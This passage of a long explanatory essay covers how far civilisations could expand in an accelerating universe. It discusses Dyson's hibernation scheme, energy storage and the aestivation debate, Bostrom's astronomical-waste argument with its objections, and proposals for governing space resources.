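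Weaker dark energy would let probes go further. If w stayed at −0.9 from now on, the affectable universe would have a radius of about 19.4 billion light years instead of 16.5, and about 60 percent more volume. At −0.8, the radius would be 23.7 billion light years and the volume nearly three times as large.

If the acceleration of cosmic expansion ended for good and nothing else intervened, there would be no limit to how far probes could travel. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes that this kind of horizon exists only in an accelerating universe. With illustrative values of w₀ = −0.8 and wₐ = −0.7, the formula takes w above −1/3, too high to drive acceleration, in about nine billion years. But cosmologists use the formula to summarise the past, and there is no good reason to trust it that far ahead. Ord expects that even if probes had unlimited reach, most matter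 would eventually decay and rival civilisations would divide up the rest.

The expansion could also reverse. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds a 93.8 percent preference for a future that may end in collapse. That figure applies only within one model of dark energy and depends on its starting assumptions, so it is not the probability that the universe will collapse. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls a collapse a remote possibility. A collapse would stop galaxies from receding, but it would also limit how long anything in them could last.

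The opposite danger is that w stays below −1 and the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies and even atoms. Some fits put w below −1 in the past, but *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) explains that this does not necessarily lead to such an ending.

For now, the expansion appears to be accelerating. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul disputed this in 2025, but *The universe is still accelerating* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) rejects their analysis, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) also reports that the acceleration continues. The figure of 16.5 billion light years remains the best single estimate, though it is more likely too low than too high if the DESI trend is real.

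### Why distant galaxies could not supply Earth

The Andromeda galaxy, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light years away, so a government on Earth would wait 5 million years for a reply from there. Reports from a probe more than 8.2 billion light years away, half the radius of the affectable universe, could never reach Earth. Only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe are closer than that.

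People on Earth could therefore choose a probe's original instructions but could not control what developed from them. Armstrong and Sandberg think their plan would help keep distant settlements faithful to those instructions, because only two or three generations of replicators would separate the settlements from Earth. If probes instead made jumps of 60 million light years, reaching a galaxy 4 billion light years away would take more than 60 generations. Reliable copying might preserve the instructions exactly, but they would still have to cover situations that nobody on Earth had foreseen. Ord warns that a civilisation's values could change so much over such long periods that it would in effect become a different civilisation.

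The difficulty of controlling groups that leave could be a reason to expand. A group that left at nearly the speed of light could get so far ahead that nobody would ever catch it. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a government worried about this might send its own "police probes" to every galaxy first, even if it had no other reason to go there.

Sending goods back from another galaxy would make little sense. A kilogram travelling at half the speed of light has 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy, hundreds of millions of times the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel, and it would also need fuel to stop. At 1 percent of light speed it would need far less energy but would take 250 million years to arrive from Andromeda.

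Energy would be easier to send than matter, but a beam spreads as it travels, so an infrared laser in Andromeda would need a lens about 240,000 kilometres across. The receiver here would have to be just as wide. Earth would have no use for the power anyway, since waste heat already limits its energy use to a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

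## Gathering and storing energy for a colder universe

A civilisation in an accelerating universe can reach only the finite matter and energy inside the affectable universe, however fast its probes travel. It could make this stock go further by living more slowly, and perhaps by saving energy until the universe is colder.

### Dyson's argument for endless life

In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) argued that life could last forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on a brain's structure, not its material, so life could eventually move from flesh into something better suited to the cold, such as a computer or a cloud of charged dust. He also assumed a scaling law: if a creature were copied into a form that ran at half the temperature, the copy would have the same thoughts at half the speed and use half as much energy for each.

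Power use falls with the square of the temperature. By Dyson's figures, a person at 300 kelvin uses about 200 watts, or 200 joules for a moment of thought lasting one second. At 3 kelvin, the same moment would last 100 seconds and take 2 joules.

Slowing down is not enough, because cold objects are bad at getting rid of heat. The most heat that a given number of electrons can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, faster than the heat life produces does, so below a certain temperature life would overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which life is active only part of the time but radiates heat all the time.

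In his scheme, the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as t^(−α), where t is the age of the universe. Total experience and total energy use are then proportional to

∫ t^(−2α) dt and ∫ t^(−3α) dt.

The first integral grows without limit if α is at most 1/2, and the second stays finite if α is more than 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8, which meets both conditions. When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, life would run at about 9 kelvin, be awake 3 percent of the time and use about 1/30,000 of its original power. A society as complex as humanity in 1979 would need 6 × 10³⁰ joules to last forever. The Sun emits that much in a little over four hours, although Dyson wrote eight.

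### The step that fails

Life in this scheme has to stay warmer than the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which Dyson expected to cool towards absolute zero as the universe expanded. But if dark energy has a constant density, accelerating expansion creates a horizon at a fixed distance. According to quantum theory, this horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature, much as a black hole does, so space would never cool to absolute zero. Krauss and Starkman pointed out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that life could not get colder than this radiation without refrigerators, which use energy.

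Once life reached that temperature, each moment of thought would use a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply would support only a finite number of moments. Hibernating would spread those moments over a longer time but would not add any.

But the limit is very distant. The horizon temperature is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and on Dyson's schedule life would take around 10⁹⁵ years to cool that far. By then it would have experienced as much as it would in 10³² years at today's pace. Krauss and Starkman accept that such limits may be more of philosophical than practical interest.

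They also raise objections that apply to any universe that expands forever. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, and the clock will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A finite machine also has a gap between its lowest energy state and the next one up. When the temperature is far below that gap, the machine can no longer process information.

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted that the energy gap rules out endless digital life. He argued that analog life could survive, because a cloud of dust grains could expand as it cooled and so always have more states available. This reply does not address the constant horizon temperature. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as saying that his scheme does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

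Whether Dyson's scheme works depends on dark energy. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, calculated that if dark energy's pressure ratio, w, stayed constant at any value above −1, the horizon temperature would fall in proportion to 1/t. That is fast enough for the scheme to work. Life could then go on forever, though each individual would have room for only a finite number of memories.

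There is some evidence that w is above −1 now. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines all six years of the Dark Energy Survey with other data and finds a preference for changing dark energy at 3.0 standard deviations. Physicists usually want five before claiming a discovery, and no measurement of the past can show what w will be in a trillion years. If the universe eventually collapsed instead, life would be worse off. Dyson found that as the background heated up, even a finite amount of experience would require infinite energy.

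### Moving stars before they are out of reach

A civilisation could also try to start with a larger stock of energy. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposes building Dyson swarms around distant stars and using the stars' own light to propel them towards home before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

If all of a star's light went into its motion, its speed after a time t would be

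v = √(2Lt/M),

where L is its luminosity and M its mass. The table uses Hooper's formulas for ordinary hydrogen-burning stars.

| Mass (Sun = 1) | Luminosity (Sun = 1) | Lifetime | Speed after a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1.8 billion years | 3.4% of light speed |
| 1 | 1 | 10 billion years | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 99 billion years | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.006 | 560 billion years | 0.2% |

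The best targets are stars of 0.2 to 1 solar masses, because heavy stars accelerate quickly but usually burn out before they arrive, and very light ones are too dim to outrun the expansion of the universe. If neither the builders nor the stars exceeded 10 percent of light speed, the civilisation could collect such stars from up to about 160 million light years away. At a limit of 1 percent, that distance falls to about 65 million light years. Galaxies 160 million light years away are already receding at 1.1 percent of light speed, so a star like the Sun would need almost a billion years of its full output just to cancel that motion.

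Hooper estimates that 30 billion years from now, the faster version would give the Local Group several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise have. Growth of 2 percent a year would use up that increase, about twelve doublings, in a little over 400 years.

The assumption that all the light's energy goes into the star's motion is very optimistic. Mirrors that reflected a Sun-like star's light in one direction would give it only 0.007 percent of light speed in a billion years, less than a hundredth of the speed in the table. To go much faster, the star would have to expel material backwards, either using up much of its own mass or relying on the builders to supply material from elsewhere. Hooper does not explain how they would do this. The real gain would probably be well below several thousand.

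*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) makes a similar estimate for mass instead of starlight. With perfect engines that turn matter into energy, a civilisation could bring home about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, although more than nine tenths of the mass within reach would be lost in the process. If thin gas and dark matter could not power the engines, the total would be about a hundred times smaller.

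Moving stars makes sense mainly for a civilisation that wants to stay in one place and keep in contact. The region Hooper considers is about a millionth of the affectable universe by volume. Settlers who used stars throughout the affectable universe, without moving them, would have far more energy in total, but cosmic expansion would eventually cut their settlements off from one another.

### Black holes as a source and a store

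Sandberg and his colleagues estimate that a typical star turns only 0.07 percent of its mass into light during its life. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts 0.7 percent of the fuel's mass into energy, but stars at least as heavy as the Sun leave much of their hydrogen unburned.

Black holes can release much more energy from a given mass than hydrogen fusion can. Gas that spirals into one heats up and radiates away about 6 percent of its mass as energy before falling in if the hole is not spinning, and up to 42 percent if it spins as fast as possible. The higher figure is 60 times what hydrogen fusion releases. A fast-spinning hole also stores up to 29 percent of its own mass as rotational energy, which a civilisation could in principle extract long after the stars had gone out.

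Physicists also expect black holes to evaporate, turning nearly all their mass into radiation. Large black holes would do this much too slowly to be useful, since one with the Sun's mass would emit about 10⁻²⁸ watts.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

Temperature matters as much as the size of the stock if the civilisation wants the energy for computing. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The entropy (disorder) that the bit loses has to go somewhere else. Putting it into surroundings at temperature T takes at least

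E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This is the Landauer limit.

| Temperature | Least energy per bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (room temperature) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K (horizon, far future) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

A computer can avoid most erasures by storing every intermediate result, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to restore its original state. This is called reversible computing, and in principle it needs almost no energy if it runs slowly enough. But heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and correcting the error means erasing information, so even an ideal computer would eventually use up its energy.

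### The case for waiting

The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of 10³⁰. Sandberg and his colleagues conclude that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather its resources, shut down almost everything and wait for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. The background radiation would cool to the horizon temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Turning the mass of Earth into energy at that time would power more bit erasures than turning all the matter in the observable universe into energy would now.

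One proposed explanation for why astronomers have found no aliens is that older civilisations have already spread through our part of the universe and are waiting for it to cool. They would have to be well coordinated, since one impatient group could reveal the others or use up the supplies.

The full factor of 10³⁰ cannot be achieved in practice because a computer warms itself. A spherical computer 50 million parsecs in radius, the size of a large supercluster, would settle at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin if it used one watt. To get close to the horizon temperature, it would have to run so slowly that radiating away the heat from one erased bit would take 10¹⁷ years.

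The paper gives two less extreme cases. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling helps less. A computer at that temperature would do about 270 million times as many erasures per joule as one at 2.7 kelvin, and the background will be that cold in about 270 billion years. But running through a supercluster's ordinary matter at this pace would take more than 10⁴⁴ years, and protons may decay long before that. To finish within 10³³ years, the computer would have to run at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin, which reduces the gain to about 360,000. (The paper lists 10⁸⁰ erasures for this case, but its own figures imply about 10⁹⁰.)

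### Whether a civilisation would lose anything by starting now

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a computer can put its entropy into any matter that is not yet in equilibrium, rather than into the background radiation. The universe is full of such matter. Each bit of its unused capacity for disorder can absorb one erased bit at any temperature, so waiting for the universe to cool gains nothing.

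Waiting starts to matter only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to the same temperature. After that, the only remaining way to erase bits is to let heat flow from the matter to the colder background. Bennett and his colleagues calculate that matter with heat capacity C at temperature T_R can then pay for

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

erasures, where T is the temperature of the background. The number grows roughly as 1/T, so at this stage patience pays.

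A civilisation with two equal blocks of matter, one at 300 kelvin and the other at 3, could use their energy in two stages. It could first power erasures with a heat engine running between the blocks until both were at 151.5 kelvin, then wait for the background to reach the horizon temperature before using the remaining heat. By the formula, the total number of erasures is exactly the same as if it had left both blocks untouched until the end, because the energy used for early computing stays in the blocks.

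Bennett and his colleagues are therefore right that a civilisation has no reason to be idle today. But in this example, the early stage provides only about three parts in 10³² of the total computing, so nearly all of it would still happen late. Sandberg's central claim, that a cold background greatly increases what a stock of energy can do, still holds for matter that has reached a uniform temperature. The explanation for the missing aliens fails, because they could be active now without giving anything up. They would even have a reason to take over more matter quickly, including matter already in equilibrium, because they could use it to build containers for background radiation and store entropy in them.

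The civilisation loses nothing in the early stage only if it keeps its waste heat. An ordinary Dyson swarm radiates its heat into space, so it would lose that energy for good. Bennett and his colleagues also caution that both sides treat the background as an unlimited place to put heat. In the far future, the background will contain so few photons that matter may exchange heat with it extremely slowly. Because of this, and because no insulation is perfect, they are unsure whether waiting would still have any benefit in a realistic model.

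Very cold places already exist, as Sandberg and his colleagues note. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, far colder than the cosmic background. But it is tiny by cosmic standards, and a computer at 10⁻⁸ kelvin that surrounded it could radiate less than a trillionth of a watt into it. A civilisation would still have to wait about 270 billion years to compute on a large scale at 10⁻⁸ kelvin. The Sun will have burned out long before then, so the extra computing could not benefit anyone on Earth.

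## Bostrom's argument about the cost of delay

A civilisation may lose little by waiting for the universe to cool once it has gathered its matter, but until it leaves its planet it loses the light of every star it might have used. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many human lives that light could have supported, and asked what this implies for someone who wants to do as much good as possible.

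### Lives forgone per second

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so if people settle them a second later, the settled civilisation has one second less at its full size. Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it has 10¹³ stars. He makes one estimate for biological people, with 10 billion living around each star, and another for people simulated on computers. For the second, he assumes that the material and energy around a star could support 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷.

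| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| People alive at one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives forgone per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives forgone per second of delay | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

The last row assumes that each life lasts a century, or about 3 billion seconds. Bostrom rounds the figures to "over 10¹³" and "about 10²⁹".

The biological estimate leaves ample energy for each person. If ten billion people shared the output of a star like the Sun, each would have nearly 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now. The computing estimate is also within the Landauer limit. At room temperature, the Sun's output could power about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second, or roughly 100,000 for each of Bostrom's operations. The larger doubt is whether simulated people would be conscious. If they would not be, only the biological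 figure counts, which is still about 30 trillion potential lives lost per second of delay.

### Ten million years against one percentage point

These numbers seem to make speed the most important thing in the world. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because extinction would lose all the future lives and delay loses only some of them. If settled space would last for T years, a delay of d years costs a fraction d/T of its value. Raising the chance of getting there by ΔP gains roughly ΔP of its value. The two are equal when

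d = ΔP × T.

If settlement lasts a billion years (T) and the chance of achieving it rises by one percentage point (ΔP), the break-even delay (d) is 10 million years. A delay that long would forgo 10²⁸ lives, at 10²³ lives per century for 100,000 centuries. That equals 1 percent of the 10³⁰ lives that a billion years of settlement would hold. Bostrom writes "over 10 million years" because many stars will burn for much longer than a billion years. Ord's figures imply that about 1 percent of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach in 50 million years, which gives a similar answer.

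Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, to minimise existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that Bostrom coined his title for the cost of delay, but many writers now use it for the loss that extinction would cause.

The conclusion requires that future lives would be worth living, that each adds to the total however many others there are, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. Bostrom thinks the last two conditions can be relaxed somewhat, but his comparison of safety with speed holds only if the discount rate is very low. If people discount the future by 1 percent a year, a year's delay reduces its value by 1 percent, so one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of one year instead of 10 million.

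### Whether merely possible people count

Many philosophers deny that we have any reason to create happy people for their own sake. People who never exist are not deprived of anything, so nobody is worse off if space is never settled. This objection applies however many people could have existed, because on this view creating each of them has no value in itself.

One reply is that the view makes it hard to rank possible people. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life or a different child with a much better one. If having either child leaves the world exactly as good as having none, the two outcomes must be equally good, which is hard to believe. Most people also think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but misery, so they already give some weight to people who don't yet exist. Together these points make it difficult to ignore possible people altogether,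 though neither proves that an empty galaxy is a tragedy.

Bostrom also considers the case in which only existing people matter. Extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster he compares in scale with world poverty, hunger and disease. He adds that some people alive now might survive long enough to benefit from settling space, if medical advances stopped ageing. Speed would then matter as well as safety, because people who died of old age before space was settled would not benefit.

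In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI that could cure ageing but might kill everyone. He assumes that a cure would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Developing the AI at once would then lengthen the average life if the chance of disaster, x, satisfied (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which allows a risk of up to 97 percent. About 170,000 people die every day, so 16 months of waiting would see as many deaths as one percentage point of extinction risk would cause, on average, among people alive now. In the 2003 calculation, avoiding the same percentage point of risk justified 10 million years of delay. The choice of whose lives to count therefore affects the result far more than any estimate of the number of stars. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom says that he would not, all things considered, endorse the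 narrower standard of counting only existing lives.

### Diminishing returns to the cosmos

A second galaxy full of happy people might add less value than the first. If lives there closely resemble those in the first, someone who cares about variety or achievement might think most of what matters has already happened.

Suppose that a flourishing civilisation confined to the solar system would achieve 80 percent of all possible value. The other 20 billion galaxies could then add only the remaining 20 percent, so delay in reaching them would lose very little value. Extinction would still lose at least 80 percent. Diminishing returns therefore strengthen Bostrom's case for safety over speed, but they also remove the astronomical numbers that put safety so far ahead of every other good cause.

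The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine such views in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They point out that if returns diminish with the value of the whole universe, the effect almost disappears. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see and may contain many other civilisations. Humanity would therefore add only a tiny fraction of the total value, and returns would barely diminish over so small an addition. To avoid this, the limit has to apply only to the difference humanity makes. This rule is strange because it makes the worth of a happy life depend on whether the person's ancestors came from Earth.

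### Survival after this century

Bostrom's comparison treats extinction as a one-time danger. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the danger recurs every century, so surviving this century is worth much less if another disaster is likely soon afterwards.

Thorstad begins with Bostrom's later claim that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, and that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would therefore save 100 million lives in expectation. He replies that this reduction is in the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Several estimates for the present century are between 15 and 20 percent, roughly 100,000 times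 higher.

If the risk is a constant r per century and each century has room for v lives, the expected number of future lives is about v(1 − r)/r, however long the stars last. The table applies this formula to capacities that Thorstad takes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

| Region settled | Lives per century | Total if nothing goes wrong | Expected, 20% risk per century | Expected, 0.1% risk |
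|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for 500 million years | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| Solar system | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |

The capacities are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The figure for the Milky Way implies about 10¹⁴ people per star, 10,000 times as many as Bostrom assumed. According to the EA Forum, Bostrom and two colleagues later estimated that at least 10¹⁸ stars could support 10³⁵ biological lives, or 10⁵⁸ simulated ones.

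The last row is also far too optimistic at high risk, because the formula assumes the galaxy is full from the first day. Even light takes 1,000 centuries to cross the Milky Way. At 20 percent risk per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 10⁻⁹⁷.

Continuing risk also shortens the delay worth accepting for greater safety. If the risk is 20 percent a century, a one-off gain of one percentage point in the chance of survival is worth about five years of delay. If the risk is 1 percent a century, the same gain is worth about a century of delay, still far less than the 10 million years in Bostrom's argument.

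Thorstad also doubts that people would fill the space available. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, one projection finds that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Even in a model where people do fill each new planet, the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how fast they spread. If ships spread at a tenth of the speed of light, spending on extinction risk does more good than spending on global health as long as later risk stays below about 1.3 percent a century. If settlers also spend 1,000 years developing each planet before moving on, the limit falls to about 0.15 percent.

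Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that risk may soon fall to a very low level for good. Settling space could help, because no single disaster on Earth would then kill everyone, although a war or a hostile AI might spread between settlements. Thorstad's averages leave out the possibility of a lasting fall in risk. A one-in-a-million chance that risk almost vanishes would be worth 10³⁰ lives in the Milky Way, 100 times the largest expected figure in the table. The arithmetic is sound, but it makes the argument depend on a small chance of an enormous outcome.

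### Tiny chances of vast value

If value rises in proportion to the number of stars used, a 0.001 percent chance of the best possible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia in the solar system. With at least 10²¹ stars in reach, the gamble has about 10¹⁶ times the expected value. Philosophers call this reasoning fanatical, and many take it as a sign of a flaw in maximising expected value. Anyone could use it to justify almost any project by claiming that the project has a chance, too small to check, of bringing about a large enough future.

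Ignoring small chances causes problems too. Suppose ten million people could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Someone who ignored chances that small would tell each of them not to bother, although together they would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Estimates of extinction risk are also not tiny, so governments have good reason to reduce it even if they care only about people alive now and their grandchildren.

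This reply supports preventing extinction, but not the claim that doing so is trillions of times better than anything else. That claim also depends on a long, low-risk future in which people settle the stars. Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed is therefore much better supported than his astronomical totals, unless one counts only existing people.

### A hundred billion stars each

If the 10²¹ stars within reach were divided among ten billion people, each person would get 100 billion, about as many as there are in the Milky Way. People now fight over far less, and such abundance might make sharing easier.

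The case for sharing is clearest for people whose wants can be satisfied. Suppose someone's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. If the economy grows a billionfold, an 80 percent share gives this person about 99 percent of the gain in satisfaction that the whole would bring, while an 80 percent chance of winning everything gives only 80 percent of it in expectation. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* uses this comparison to argue that a country leading in AI should share the benefits. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that trying to take everything also risks war, which could destroy more than the winner would gain.

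Groups with different goals can also both get nearly everything they want. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that wants a comfortable human civilisation and another that wants as much happiness as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy, so the second would give up only one part in 20 billion.

Someone whose wants grow with the supply of resources would still want more after getting 100 billion stars. They might want twice as many years of bliss, twice as many copies of themselves, or more galaxies than a rival. To them, an 80 percent share of the stars is worth the same as an 80 percent chance of getting them all, so the only reason to make a deal is to avoid the losses from fighting. Two such groups that want different things from the same stars have little to trade, because each star one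 group uses is lost to the other. If each group wants a larger share than the other, no amount of resources can satisfy both.

Wealth so far has not made people markedly more generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires' $16 trillion could earn about $800 billion a year, of which they give away around $50 billion, or 6 percent. As people satisfy the wants that have natural limits, unlimited wants also make up more of what they bargain over.

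Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes one hopeful exception, in which people value simulated copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as some good that everyone values. If a million of them pool their resources to make the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have made alone, and is 1,000 times better off by their own standards than if they had all made copies. But this works only if the group can stop its members from using their share to make copies of themselves while the others contribute.

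### Why abundance might not be enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a rich, free and peaceful civilisation could miss most of the value within its reach. It might mistreat conscious computer programs because the law regards them as property. It might misunderstand what makes a life go well, or stay small when a larger population would be better. Its inhabitants could be content and never notice these mistakes.

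They illustrate this with a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors drawn at random, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of about 0.07. These results depend heavily on multiplying the factors. Averaging them would give the same future a score of 0.74. Multiplying makes sense for some combinations, such as the number of people and how happy they are, but less obviously for others, such as happiness and diversity.

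Bargaining could also go wrong through threats. A group that cared nothing about animals could threaten to torture them unless another group handed over its galaxies. If suffering is much worse than happiness is good, carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh most of the good the rest of civilisation achieved.

The implications of Bostrom's argument depend on how good the future would be if humanity survived. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival and that the future would then be 10 percent as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk of extinction would gain 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, if humanity survives, would gain 90 percent of 80 percent, or 72 percent. The second gain is 36 times the first, but that compares complete solutions to both problems,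 and nobody knows how to make the distant future ten times better. MacAskill accepts that this is the strongest objection to his approach.

### Agreeing rules before anyone claims the stars

Existing space law does not settle who may own resources on this scale, and MacAskill worries that whoever arrives first will keep them. He suggests several kinds of rule:

- Countries could require international approval before anyone claims or uses large amounts of space resources.
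- An agreement could take effect only when a trigger is met, for example when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.
- New space laws could make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement.
- Any such rule could expire unless countries renewed it.

The last idea has a precedent in Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also proposes renewal clauses for treaties on space resources.

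The best time to agree to share power may be before anyone knows who will win. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that the gain from such a deal shrinks over time, so both sides should want to make it early. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a guide from a careers charity, suggests that governments might find it easier to agree on distant star systems than on asteroid mining, because they would give up nothing they expect to use soon. It acknowledges that such agreements may not last long enough to matter.

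The same guide sets out the case that rules are premature. Later decisions could override them, especially if advanced AI transforms politics first. If the rules did last, they might lock in a worse system than later generations would have designed. MacAskill concedes that the governments and companies concerned are not seriously discussing his proposals, probably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

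*Liberalism Forever*, by Goldstein and Salib, doubts that special rules for sharing space resources are needed. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates the world market today. Trade moves resources to the people who can make the most of them, whoever owned them first, and governments can break up monopolies. Common ownership weakens the incentive to develop anything, while dividing every star among billions of owners would make it very hard to reach a deal. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear property rights in medium-sized bundles, even if those rights go to whoever arrives first.

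First claims need not determine how people eventually use a resource, but they do determine who gets paid for it, and someone who starts with nothing to sell cannot buy a galaxy. A court on Earth also cannot break up a monopoly billions of light years away. Markets may therefore be a good way to exchange shares of the cosmos without being a fair way to initially distribute them.

The objection that rules are premature is convincing against a permanent division of the stars, but much less so against a temporary ban on claiming them. By Ord's figures, a century spent negotiating would put only about one galaxy in 50 million out of reach. But a ban on ownership would not stop probes that had already left, so the agreement would also have to control launches from the solar system.
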